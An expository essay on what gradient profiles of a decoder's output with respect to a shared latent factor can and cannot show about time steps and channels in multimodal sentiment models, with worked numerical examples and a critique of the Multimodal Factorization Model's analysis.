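# What Gradients Can and Cannot Say About Time Steps and Channels in Multimodal Sequence Models

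## What is being explained, and what is a gradient?

A multimodal sequence model is a machine-learning model that takes in several kinds of signal, called modalities, from the same stretch of time and computes a prediction from all of them together. One common use is sentiment analysis, where the model might take a video of someone talking about a film and use their words, the sound of their voice and the movements of their face to estimate how favourable their opinion is.

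The model outputs a number without explaining it. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to explain such outputs with gradients, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to a small change in another. Gradients can be used to score each pixel in a photograph or each moment in a video clip, and people tend to assume that the highest-scoring moments are the ones that mattered.

### One clip as three tables

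Suppose a reviewer on YouTube says "this movie was different" and frowns. The words could be praise or criticism, but the frown shows that the opinion is negative. *MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show why text alone can be insufficient. Its corpus holds 2,199 opinion segments, cut from 93 videos by 89 speakers. The segments average 4.2 seconds and 12 words. Five online workers rated each segment from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive), and the average rating is the label a model has to predict.

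Before a model can use the clip, software has to align the signals, because the corpus has 30 face measurements and 1,000 sound measurements a second but far fewer words. The usual method, which *Integrating Multimodal Information in Large Pretrained Transformers* (2019) describes for this corpus, is to find where each word begins and ends in the audio and average the voice and face measurements over that interval, so that each word becomes one time step. The clip has 12 words in 4.2 seconds, so a word lasts about a third of a second, or about ten video frames. Averaging therefore turns a frown that lasts three frames into a fainter frown across the whole word.

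The result is three tables with the same columns. Each column is a time step, and each row is a channel, meaning one number tracked over time. The values below are invented.

| Words | This | movie | was | different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vector, 1st number | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Word vector, 2nd number | −0.20 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 0.29 |

| Voice | This | movie | was | different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
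| Pitch (Hz) | 182 | 176 | 171 | 158 |
| Energy (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

| Face | This | movie | was | different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brow lowering (0 to 5) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Raised lip corners (0 to 5) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Real tables are much taller. A word vector, a list of numbers that stands for a word, typically has 300 entries, so the words in an average 12-word segment take up 3,600 numbers. The voice and face data add more.

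### From the tables to a prediction, and back

An encoder is the part of the model that turns the three tables into a short list of numbers. The list is called a latent factor because the model computes it and nobody recorded it. For the clip it might be f = (−0.8, 0.3). A predictor then turns f into a rating, say −1.4.

Some models also have a decoder, which reconstructs the three tables from the latent factor. Its output is called the generated sequence. For the clip, the generated pitch might be 180, 175, 173, 163, which is close to the recorded row but not identical. Sentiment alone does not determine how a person sounds, so in the Multimodal Factorization Model (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Factorized Multimodal Representations*), the decoder for each modality also receives a factor specific to that modality. Training adjusts all the parts together to bring the predicted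 rating close to the label and the generated tables close to the recorded ones. The factor that all modalities share, and that training fits to the label, is called the target factor f.

Once the encoder has mixed the tables, nobody can tell from −1.4 whether it came from the word "different", the falling pitch or the frown. It is easier to tell with models that each use only one kind of input. For the sentence "And quite honestly I wish I've seen this over the summer", Zadeh and colleagues' words-only model gave 0.14, close to neutral, while a model that used only facial gestures, here a smile and a nod, gave 1.97. A model that combined them gave 1.4, against a human rating of 1.6. So the face supplied most of the positive sentiment that the text lacked. We don't know when in the segment it did so, because the annotators marked only whether a segment contained a smile or a nod, not when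 they occurred.

Knowing which moments mattered is also useful for debugging. The videos in this corpus differ in microphone, camera, lighting and distance from the speaker, and a model could learn an accidental link between, say, a noisy recording and a bad review. If the important moments turned out to be pauses full of hiss, a developer would know that something was wrong. Another use is to give the user a rationale. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation and can then compensate for the model's weaknesses. Both uses require a map that matches what the model computes (faithfulness), not just one that people find convincing (plausibility).

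### Derivative, gradient, Jacobian

A derivative is a local rate of change. It measures how much an output changes per unit of change in an input, for very small changes. For y = x², the derivative at x = 3 is 6. Raising x from 3 to 3.01 raises y from 9 to 9.0601, an increase of 6 times 0.01 plus a tiny remainder. Raising x from 3 to 4 raises y by 7, and lowering x from 3 to 0 lowers y by only 9, whereas a steady rate of 6 would lower it by 18. The derivative is still correct, but it only describes how y changes near x = 3.

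A function with several inputs has one such rate for each input, found by changing that input while holding the others fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates, which *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (2018) writes as a row. For example, if s = u × v, with u = 2 and v = 5, the gradient is (5, 2). Raising u by 0.01 raises s from 10 to 10.05, a rate of 5. Raising v by 0.01 instead raises s to 10.02, a rate of 2. The input with the smaller value has the larger derivative here. The rate for u equals v, so if v were 0, changing u would not change s.

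Products like this are a simplified but reasonable model of how people talk. Zadeh and colleagues found that segments containing the word "really" shifted towards positive ratings when accompanied by a smile or nod, and towards negative ratings when accompanied by a frown or a shake of the head. The word amplifies the expression or gesture that accompanies it, so its effect on the rating depends on that expression or gesture.

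With several outputs, each output has a gradient of its own. Stacked as rows, these gradients form a table called the Jacobian. Add a second output, r = 3u + v, at the same values of u and v:

| Output | Rate for u | Rate for v |
|---|---|---|
| s = u × v | 5 | 2 |
| r = 3u + v | 3 | 1 |

We need a table of this kind for a decoder. For example, u and v could be two entries of a latent factor, and s and r could be the pitch the decoder generates for two neighbouring words.

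The chain rule multiplies the rates of successive stages. Suppose that a slight increase in brow lowering at "different" changes one entry of f at a rate of 0.5, and that the prediction changes at a rate of −2 with that entry. Then the prediction changes with brow lowering at a rate of 0.5 times −2, or −1, through that entry. If several routes lead from the same input to the same output, their products are added. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the same rule for whole lists of numbers, with Jacobians in place of single rates and matrix multiplication in place of ordinary multiplication. Software applies the rule backwards from the output, so a single backward pass gives the derivative of the predicted rating with respect to every cell of all three tables. This efficiency is a large part of why gradients became so popular as explanations.

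### Attribution, saliency and contribution

Attribution means dividing the responsibility for a model's output among the parts of its input. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) treats this task for time series as filling in a table of the same shape as the input, with a relevance score in each cell. Such a table is called a saliency map.

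The classic gradient version was developed for photographs. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel and dropped the sign. For colour images, they kept the largest of the three results for each pixel. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the derivatives are that function's weights. They also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs the least change to move the score the most.

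To get one score per time step in the clip, channels have to be merged in a similar way, and the choice of rule can change which time step scores higher. Suppose two channels have derivatives of 4 and 0 at one time step and 3 and 3 at the next. The first time step scores higher if we keep the largest value (4 against 3), but the second scores higher if we add the squares (18 against 16).

A gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. It can be large even when the pixel's current value adds almost nothing to the score. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at", which overstates what the gradient shows.

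To measure how much a part of the input adds, one compares the output with what it would have been without that part. A network needs a number in every cell, so the missing part has to be replaced with a stand-in value, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the idea to the way people assign blame, by imagining the same situation with the cause absent. They propose a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes a baseline as an uninformative input that gets a score near zero from the model. The contribution of a part is the output with that part in place minus the output with the baseline in its place. The part can be a single cell or a whole column, such as everything the face did during "different".

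Usage in the field is looser than this. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention "relevance" and "contribution" as other names for attribution scores in general. This loose usage blurs the difference between a gradient and a contribution, which a simple model can show. Let y = 3x, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0. The gradient is 3. The contribution of x is 6, because y is 6 at x = 2 and 0 at the baseline. At x = 0.1 the gradient is still 3, but the contribution is 0.3. If the baseline were 2, the contribution of x = 2 would be 0 and the gradient would still be 3.

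That last case can arise with real data. No speaker has a pitch of 0 Hz, so the speaker's own average might be a more natural baseline for the pitch row. A word spoken at exactly that average would then contribute nothing through its pitch, even if the prediction responded steeply to pitch.

With two inputs, ranking them by derivative can give the opposite order to ranking them by contribution. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts the capital from two investments after ten years as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more if it goes into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then against a baseline of zero the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as 1,000, but its total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) Ancona and colleagues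 call the derivatives a local attribution and the dollar contributions a global one.

Even for linear models, where nothing is hidden, two sensible measures of importance can disagree. Simonyan and colleagues use the size of the weight, while Sundararajan and colleagues observe that practitioners who debug a linear model look at the weight times the value. The weight is the right measure for deciding what to change next. With a baseline of zero, the product accounts for the current output, which is normally what a person wants explained when they ask which moments of a clip carried the sentiment.

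Tsai and colleagues nevertheless use the gradient of the generated sequence to analyse what they call "the contribution of each modality for every time step". Whether "contribution" is the right word depends on when a large gradient at a time step justifies saying that the step contributed.

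## How does the gradient of a generated sequence point to particular moments?

Tsai and colleagues compute the gradient of the generated words, voice and face with respect to the latent factor from which the model predicts sentiment. The gradient measures how much each moment of the generated sequences would change if that factor changed slightly. If the generated voice would change a lot at "different" and hardly at all at "movie", the gradient peaks at "different". The meaning of such a peak depends on how training ties the factor to the label and to the three series.

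### The Multimodal Factorization Model

The model encodes a clip as one shared factor, called the target factor f, and three private factors. The encoder computes f from all three modalities together and each private factor from a single modality. The target factor is meant to carry the sentiment, while the private factors carry whatever else the decoders need, such as the speaker's usual pitch.

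The predictor uses only f, whereas the decoder for modality i uses both f and the private factor aᵢ:

x̂ᵢ = Decoderᵢ(aᵢ, f)

Each factor is computed from another list of numbers, called its code. The encoders output the codes, and small networks turn the shared code z into f and each private code zᵢ into aᵢ. The private encoders and the decoders are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward from each step to the next. The shared code comes from a Memory Fusion Network, an earlier model for combining modalities, but another fusion model could replace it.

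Training minimises the sum of three terms. The reconstruction term is the sum of the squared differences between the recorded and generated tables. For the pitch row of the invented clip, the differences are 2, 1, −2 and −5, so the row adds 4 + 1 + 4 + 25 = 34. The prediction term is the squared difference between the predicted rating and the label. With a prediction of −1.4 and a label of −1.6, it is 0.04, which is so small beside 34 that channels such as pitch need rescaling before training.

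The remaining term, prior matching, compares the codes of the training clips with random draws from a standard normal distribution, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty, called the maximum mean discrepancy, grows as the two sets become less alike, and a constant λ sets its weight. This penalty pushes the shared and private codes towards independence, so that they don't store the same information.

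Tsai and colleagues demonstrate this separation with images rather than speech. They randomly paired 100,000 images of handwritten digits and house numbers, requiring only that both images in a pair show the same digit. They then fixed one code, drew the others at random and examined what the decoders generated. According to the paper, the shared code controlled the digit and the private codes controlled the style. This is an easy case, because the two images in a pair share nothing except the digit. When a person talks, the words, voice and face share much more than sentiment. A joke or a change of topic can leave traces in all three, and the reconstruction term favours storing those traces in f if they help the decoders.

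The evidence for the sentiment clips is less direct. The full model gives each modality its own private factor. Compared with a version that had one private factor for all modalities together, it reduced the error of the reconstructed voice from 0.0452 to 0.0384 and raised accuracy at telling positive from negative clips from 77.3% to 78.1%. Separate private factors therefore seem to help somewhat, but neither number measures what f contains.

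### From Jacobian to profile

To compute the profile for a clip, one runs the encoders once to obtain f and the private factors. One then holds the private factors fixed and treats f as a free variable. (If the clip itself changed, the private factors would normally change too.) Each time step t has its own Jacobian, with a row for every generated channel and a column for every entry of f. Squaring all its entries and adding them up gives a single number, the squared Frobenius norm, and the gradient profile lists this number for each time step:

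gᵢ(t) = ‖∂x̂ᵢ(t)/∂f‖² = the sum of (∂x̂ᵢ,c(t)/∂fⱼ)² over all channels c and factor entries j

Suppose f has two entries and the decoder generates two rescaled voice channels, pitch and energy, over three time steps. The derivatives below are invented.

| Time step | Pitch: rates for f₁, f₂ | Energy: rates for f₁, f₂ | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 |

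At step 2, the calculation is 2² + 1² + 0² + 2² = 9. The 9 measures how strongly the pitch and energy respond to small changes in f₁ and f₂. Raising f₁ by 0.01 changes the pitch by 0.02 and leaves the energy unchanged, so the squared changes add up to 0.0004. Raising f₂ by 0.01 instead changes the pitch by 0.01 and the energy by 0.02, which adds up to 0.0005. The total is 0.0009, or 9 times 0.01². Because the profile uses squares, it exaggerates differences. Step 2 scores nine times as high as step 1, but its typical response is only three times as large.

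The same table can also show which channel responds. At step 2, pitch accounts for 5 of the 9 and energy for 4. Tsai and colleagues' formula combines the channels, so finding out whether a peak in the voice comes from pitch or energy requires keeping their sums separate. The formula also discards the signs, so a peak is the same whether a more positive f would raise or lower the pitch.

Another weakness of the definition is that the scale of f is arbitrary, because prior matching applies to the codes, not to the factors that the model computes from them. An otherwise identical model could store f₁ at a tenth of its size and multiply it by ten wherever it is needed. Every prediction and every generated number would stay the same, but the derivatives with respect to f₁ would be ten times as large. The profile would change from 1, 9, 2 to 100, 405, 101, so step 3 would score almost the same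 as step 1 instead of twice as high.

Tsai and colleagues differentiate with respect to f, but differentiating with respect to the code z would remove most of this freedom. Training pushes every entry of z towards a variance of 1, so a step of one unit would mean roughly the same thing for each entry.

Even without such rescaling, the height of a profile is hard to compare between models. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) penalised the same norm during training so that small disturbances of an image would change a classifier's output less. For handwritten digits, the norm was 32.9 without regularisation and 1.1 with the penalty, while test accuracy was 98.9% and 99.0%. The profile uses the squared norm, which differs by a factor of almost 900 between these two models despite their nearly identical accuracy. Their Jacobian runs from an image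 to class scores rather than from a factor to a series, but I expect the same problem with decoders. The relative heights of time steps within a single model are more informative.

### Summing the channels too early

Adding up the output channels before taking the gradient is a common programming shortcut, but it gives the wrong profile. As Hoffman and colleagues explain, differentiation software first has to combine a list of outputs with a fixed vector into a single number, and does not return the derivatives of the whole list at once. Adding up the channels is the easiest way to do this, but it amounts to using a vector of ones, so the software returns the sum of the Jacobian's rows.

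At step 2, the rows are (2, 1) for pitch and (0, 2) for energy. Their sum is (2, 3), and the squares of its entries add up to 13 instead of 9. The extra 4 comes from the overlap between the rows, since both channels rise with f₂. If energy fell with f₂ at the same rate, its row would be (0, −2), the sum would be (2, −1) and the result would be 5, although the correct value would still be 9. Two channels with exactly opposite rows would cancel out, so a moment at which both respond strongly would score 0.

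The mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't affect every time step. At steps 1 and 3 the rows don't overlap, so the faulty code gives 1, 13, 2, which looks like a plausible profile with its peak in the right place. Correct code differentiates each channel separately and squares the results before adding them.

The sum of the rows has legitimate uses. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) use it to study networks that divide their input space into regions and apply a single linear rule within each. The summed rows give a point called the centroid, which helps describe the region. The norm is a different quantity, which they estimate separately.

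### How many passes does it take?

Software can apply the chain rule backwards or forwards. Reverse mode works backwards from one generated number, so each pass gives one row of the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of that number with respect to every entry of f. Forward mode starts from one entry of f and works forwards through the decoder, so each pass gives one column, which contains the derivatives of every generated number with respect to that entry.

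Suppose f has 32 entries. With 300 numbers per word, the words of an average segment require 3,600 passes in reverse mode but only 32 in forward mode. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, recommends forward mode for functions with many more outputs than inputs. The input gradient is the opposite case, with thousands of inputs and one output.

With forward mode, computing profiles for all 2,199 segments of the sentiment corpus would take about 70,000 passes through a small decoder. That is a modest amount of computing, so it is no reason to profile only a few clips.

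For much larger factors, a random estimate can replace the exact calculation. Walker and colleagues state that if a random vector v has one entry for each entry of f, and its entries are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, then the average of ‖Jv‖² over many draws approaches the squared Frobenius norm of J. This amounts to nudging all the entries of f at once in a random direction, recording the squared response, repeating, and averaging the results.

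Random signs are enough for the example. With v = (1, 1), the response at step 2 is (3, 2), and its squares add up to 13. With v = (1, −1), the response is (1, −2), which gives 5. The other two sign patterns give the same two values, so the average is 9, the correct value. A single draw is off by 4. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so averaging 16 draws would reduce it to 1.

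One can also put the random vector on the output side, as both papers do when they train classifiers, which is convenient because training already involves a backward pass. This is less suitable for a profile, because a random vector that covers the whole generated sequence estimates only the total over all time steps, and each step would need its own backward passes. With the random vector on the factor side, one forward pass gives an estimate for every time step.

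Hoffman and colleagues scale each random vector to length 1, so the result has to be multiplied by the number of outputs. Their algorithm includes this multiplication, but one of the formulas in their text omits it. Using that formula for individual time steps would make a word profile 300 times too low but a voice profile with two channels only 2 times too low. They also found that a single draw per example was enough in training with batches of 100 images, where the errors partly cancel across the batch. The profile of one clip has no batch to average over, so a single draw may not be enough.

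### The one published profile

Tsai and colleagues plotted the profile for a single video from the sentiment corpus. They report that it rises where the speaker uses positive words, such as "very profound and deep", and where the voice is hesitant or emphatic. They describe no example from the face.

These are sensible places for a sentiment model to react, and the result shows that the profile can vary over time in a way people can interpret. However, a single video is thin evidence for the method, and the researchers do not explain why they chose this one out of the 93. In the appendix, they extend a separate analysis, which compares whole modalities across a dataset, to a second corpus, but they do not show the gradient for a second video.

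The paper also gives no score for how well the peaks match the phrases, so it is hard to tell how surprising the match is. "Very profound and deep" is four words long, so a peak placed at random in an average 12-word segment would land on it one time in three. To judge the match, a reader would need to know how many peaks there were, how high a rise had to be to count as a peak, and how many peaks fell on words with no obvious sentiment.

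A control is missing too. One option is to compute the same profile for a model with random weights, to see whether the peaks depend on training at all. Another is to differentiate with respect to the private factor instead of f. If the generated voice at an emphatic word responds strongly to both factors, the decoder may simply be sensitive at that moment, whatever the source of the change. Only a peak that is specific to f would suggest a link with the content of the shared factor. (Whether a match with human intuition would prove much even then is a question for a later section.)

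### Little reuse since 2018

Almost no later work seems to use the profile directly. No well-known paper up to October 2026 applies it to another model or dataset. An obscure use may exist, since Tsai and colleagues define the profile only in an appendix. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed their code with 67 stars, ten forks and no changes since August 2020.

The split into shared and private factors has been more successful. *From Orthogonality to Dependency* (2024) uses it for time series from several sensors, but gives each time step its own latent variables. A gradient with respect to the shared variables at step 7 would therefore be tied to that step, whereas f summarises the whole clip. The link would not be exact, because the variables at each step also depend on those at earlier steps.

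*MUNITE* (2026), a model that generates any modality from any others, also gathers information from several modalities in a shared latent representation. To control training, it blocks the reconstruction gradient along certain paths while still letting information flow forward through them. Software therefore computes a derivative of zero along a blocked path even though the path affects the output, so anyone using input gradients to explain such a model would have to remove the block first.

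The measure most similar to the profile is the "dependency measure" in *A Study of Posterior Stability for Time-Series Latent Diffusion* (2024). It applies to decoders that generate each step from a latent variable and the preceding steps, and it estimates how much each of these inputs affects the current step. Its motivation is posterior collapse, a known failure in which the latent variable loses its influence on the decoder. The measure draws on integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value instead of taking the gradient at one point. Tsai and colleagues' profile covers only the latent factor, so it cannot show whether the preceding steps matter more. A profile close to zero throughout a clip would still be a warning that the decoder is ignoring f.

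A simpler variation replaces the tiny change with a large one. *3D-Var Data Assimilation using a Variational Autoencoder* (2023) uses observations to correct forecasts, and its decoder generates values on a geographical grid. The researchers raise one latent number by 1, decode again and map the difference. Lowering the number by 1 does not produce exactly the opposite map, because the decoder is nonlinear, and the response also depends on the number's starting value. A gradient captures neither effect. For a speech decoder with 32 factor entries, the same test would take 64 extra decodings per clip, one up and one down for each entry. It would show whether the peak at "different" persists when f changes by a larger amount.

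## Does the profile show what the model used, or what the factor produces?

The profile shows what the factor produces. It measures how the decoder's output responds to f, and the decoder runs after the encoders have processed the clip. The profile contains no derivative of the encoders, so it can't show whether the model relied on the frown at "different" to arrive at f.

The two often coincide, because a moment that expresses sentiment strongly tends to be useful to read. But they can point to different moments, even in a model with two inputs and a single latent number.

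### Three derivatives

| Derivative | What changes | What responds | Part of the model involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder gradient (squared and summed in the profile) | Target factor f | Generated time step | Decoder |
| Encoder gradient | Recorded time step | Target factor f | Encoder |
| Input gradient | Recorded time step | Predicted rating | Encoder and predictor |

Only the encoder gradient and the input gradient concern what the model used from the recording. The input gradient combines the encoder gradient with the predictor's response to f through the chain rule. The predictor receives only f, so the input gradient covers the whole route from clip to rating.

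The decoder gradient and the encoder gradient do not determine each other. They are easy to confuse because both relate f to a time step and have one number for each pairing of a channel with an entry of f. Suppose two models have the same decoder, but one computes f from words, voice and face, and the other from words alone. If both get f = (−0.8, 0.3) and the same private factors for a clip, their face profiles are identical. The second model's profile could therefore peak at the frown even though the model did not use the face to predict sentiment.

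Something similar can happen in the published model. Tsai and colleagues trained an additional network that infers the codes when one modality is missing, so the model can generate, for example, a clip's words from its voice and face. A word profile computed for such a clip could have peaks even though the model received no words.

### A steep slope in a noisy channel

Let f be a single number with a standard normal distribution, and let two recorded numbers depend on it:

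x₁ = 2f + noise with variance 4

x₂ = f + noise with variance 0.25

The two noises are normal and independent of each other and of f. For example, x₁ could be the pitch at one word and x₂ the brow lowering at another, both rescaled. A decoder that has learned these relationships generates 2f and f, so its slopes are 2 and 1, and the profile is 4 and 1. By this measure, x₁ matters four times as much as x₂.

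Now consider a model that has to estimate f from the recording. Dividing x₁ by 2 gives an estimate of f with an error variance of 4/4 = 1. Taking x₂ as it stands gives an estimate with an error variance of 0.25. There is also the estimate one would make without any data, which is 0, with an error variance of 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are in the proportion 1 to 4 to 1. They have to add up to 1, which gives:

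estimate of f = (1/6)(x₁/2) + (4/6)x₂ = 0.083x₁ + 0.667x₂

The encoder gradient is therefore 0.083 for x₁ and 0.667 for x₂. The profile value is four times as large for x₁ as for x₂, but the model responds eight times as strongly to x₂, or 64 times if we also square these derivatives.

Differences in scale don't explain this. x₁ has a variance of 8 and x₂ a variance of 1.25, but a change of one standard deviation moves the estimate by only 0.24 for x₁, compared with 0.75 for x₂. Leaving out one input at a time gives the same ranking. The best estimate has an expected squared error of 0.167 with both inputs, 0.2 without x₁, and 0.5 without x₂.

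The two rankings differ because of the noise. If both noise variances were 1, the best weights would be 0.333 and 0.167, in the same proportion as the slopes. The decoder generates an expected value for each step, and its slope doesn't depend on how widely real recordings scatter around that value. The best encoder weights do depend on that scatter, because the encoder works with real recordings.

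The gap may be smaller in a model that also has to reconstruct its input. A model with one latent number, trained only to reconstruct x₁ and x₂ with the least squared error, would weight x₁ about 3.6 times as heavily as x₂, because x₁ accounts for most of the variation. Tsai and colleagues train for reconstruction and prediction together, so their encoder's weights are probably a compromise between the two goals, and the private factors take over part of the reconstruction. Measuring how far the two rankings diverge for real clips would require computing both gradients for the same clips, which they did not do.

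### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then interpreted the weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. In the example above, the filter is (0.083, 0.667) and the pattern is (2, 1).

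A filter must pick up the signal and cancel whatever interferes with it. Cancelling interference can require a large weight on a channel that contains no signal. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1), although the pattern is (1, 0).

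They point out that time steps can behave the same way. A classifier that detects a brain response may compare activity before and after a stimulus and give both intervals large weights, even though the first contains no response. In speech, a reviewer's pitch at "this" might be just her usual pitch, while her pitch at "different" is her usual pitch plus a shift that expresses her opinion. A good model subtracts the first pitch from the second. Its input gradient is equally large at both words, but the profile with respect to the opinion is zero at "this".

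Both maps are correct here. The model does use "this", and changing the pitch there would change the rating, but the input gradient doesn't show that the reviewer expressed an opinion at that word. Nor does the profile show that the model ignored it. A developer who worries that a model relies on microphone hiss needs the input gradient. The pattern is more useful to a psychologist who wants to know where sentiment appears in a clip, provided that the model has learned it correctly.

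For linear models, Haufe and colleagues prove that one can convert a filter into a pattern. With a single factor, the formula is:

pattern = (covariance matrix of the data × filter) / variance of the estimated factor

In the example, the covariance matrix has the rows (8, 2) and (2, 1.25). Multiplying it by the filter gives (2, 1). The estimated factor has a variance of 0.833, a little less than that of f. Dividing (2, 1) by this variance gives the final pattern, (2.4, 1.2), which has the same proportions as the true slopes.

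They also tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, in which the signal made up 10% of the data and a distractor and noise made up the rest. The correlation between the classifier weights and the true pattern was between 0.44 and 0.76, depending on the regularisation, and rose to between 0.96 and 0.99 after conversion. Even with penalties that favour small or sparse weights, the classifiers gave large weights to a corner of the grid where there was no signal.

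The same pattern results from a regression that predicts each channel from the estimated factor. A decoder does nearly the same when it learns to generate the clip from f with the least squared error. For a linear decoder without private factors, the profile would be exactly the squared pattern. Haufe and colleagues suggest a regression of this kind for nonlinear models too, where no general conversion formula exists. The profile therefore resembles an established method, but they developed that method to find signals in the brain, and they warn against confusing the pattern with the weights that a classifier applies.

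The profile holds private factors fixed, which changes the comparison somewhat. If the private factor for the voice already accounts for an emphatic tone, the decoder can produce it with little contribution from f, so the profile can be low at that moment even though the tone clearly expresses sentiment.

A pattern also depends on how well the model has extracted the factor. If hiss has leaked into f, the decoder will learn to generate hiss from f, and the noisy moments will show up in the profile. The same happens with anything that accompanies sentiment in the training clips. For example, if people who like a film laugh more often, the generated voice may respond strongly to f at laughs, whether or not the encoder uses them.

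*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli*, a guide to relating brain activity to speech over a range of time lags, also warns against interpreting the weights of a model that reconstructs speech from brain signals. It recommends using the converted weights only for interpretation, because they are not guaranteed to predict new responses well. The converted weights (the pattern) and the original weights (the filter) can both describe the same fitted model, but they are not interchangeable.

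### The choice of latent coordinates

Even as a description of what the factor produces, the profile depends on how the model stores the factor. The arbitrary scale of f makes the heights of peaks unreliable and can also reverse their order.

Suppose a decoder's step A depends on f₁ with a slope of 1, and its step B depends on f₂ with a slope of 2. The profile is 1 for A and 4 for B. If the model instead stores g, where f₁ = 3g, the slope of A with respect to g is 3, and the profile becomes 9 for A and 4 for B. The most important step changes from B to A, although the model's outputs stay the same.

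The input gradient doesn't have this problem, because the encoder gradient for the first entry shrinks to a third while the predictor's response to that entry triples, so their product stays the same.

One remedy is to multiply each derivative by the standard deviation of its factor entry across many clips. If f₁ has a standard deviation of 1, g has a standard deviation of one third, and 3 times one third is 1 again. The result measures how much a time step would change if f varied as much as it normally does between clips. If the entries are correlated, the calculation requires their full covariance matrix C. The profile at each step is then the sum of the diagonal entries of JCJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian for that step. Rescaling the entries or mixing them linearly does not change this sum.

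This remedy is only partial. A network could store f₁ nonlinearly, for example as f₁ = g³. The slope of f₁ with respect to g is then 3 for a clip with f₁ = 1 and 0.75 for a clip with f₁ = 0.125. The standard deviation of g is the same for both clips, so it can't correct for the difference, and step A would score 16 times as high in one clip as in the other. The standard deviation also depends on the choice of clips. In a corpus with a single speaker, an entry that stores the speaker's manner of talking might hardly vary, and scaling would shrink its influence almost to nothing.

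### Following the direction that changes the rating

Scaling treats every entry of f as equally relevant, but the predictor may use some entries heavily and ignore others. If the rating depends only on f₁, and f₂ stores the review's topic, the peak of 4 at step B is unrelated to the predicted sentiment.

A directional profile deals with this by moving f in only one direction. The simplest version moves f along p, the gradient of the rating with respect to f, and records the squared response of each generated step. With p = (1, 0), the profile of 1 and 4 becomes 1 and 0, so step B drops out. This also takes less compute than the full profile, because a single direction needs only one forward pass through the decoder, after a backward pass through the predictor to find p. The signs of the responses before squaring show whether a more positive rating goes with a higher or a lower generated pitch.

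The direction of a gradient also depends on the coordinates. If the rating is f₁ + f₂, its gradient with respect to f₁ and f₂ is p = (1, 1), and moving by p changes A by 1 and B by 2. If we write f₁ as 3g, the gradient with respect to g and f₂ is (3, 1). Moving by (3, 1) raises g by 3 and therefore f₁ by 9, so A changes by 9 while B still changes by 2.

The covariance matrix helps here too. Instead of p, one can use the direction:

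v = Cp / (pᵀCp)

For a linear predictor, v is the average change in f that accompanies a one-point rise in the predicted rating across clips. It comes from applying Haufe and colleagues' conversion to the predictor's weights on f instead of a classifier's weights on the data. When f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, v is (0.5, 0.5), and A changes by 0.5 and B by 1 in either set of coordinates.

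Using C has a drawback when entries are correlated. Suppose that the rating depends only on f₁, but f₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Then v = (1, 0.5), and step B changes by 1, as much as step A, although the predictor ignores f₂. Similarly, if certain topics attract better reviews, this correlation brings the topic back into the profile. Moving along p alone would keep the topic out, but the profile would then depend on the coordinates.

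The directional profile is a better measure of how the predicted sentiment would appear in the generated clip, but it still cannot show what the encoder used. In the example with x₁ and x₂, f has only one entry, so there is only one direction. The directional profile is therefore the same 4 and 1, up to a common scale, even though the encoder relies mostly on x₂.

### Does the target factor contain only the target?

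The reconstruction term favours storing more than sentiment in f, and training sets no direct penalty on the extra content.

With enough room in f, the extra content could be considerable. Even if a model separates everything as intended, the speaker's usual pitch can be added to the shared code as a new entry, and the private voice code can then store some other detail of the voice. The predictor can ignore the new entry, the voice decoder still receives everything it had before, and the codes can remain independent, so the training objective does not favor the original model. But the voice profile now includes the effect of the speaker's usual pitch, which may be much larger than the effect of sentiment.

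Separating the content within f is even harder. Suppose z₁ stores sentiment, z₂ stores topic, and the two are independent and standard normal. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. If the encoder outputs these mixtures instead, the next layer can undo the mixing, leaving the reconstructions, predictions and prior-matching penalty unchanged. The training objective therefore can't be used to determine which version is correct. Locatello and others (2019) showed more generally that, in unsupervised learning, data alone cannot determine which set of independent factors is the true one without further assumptions.

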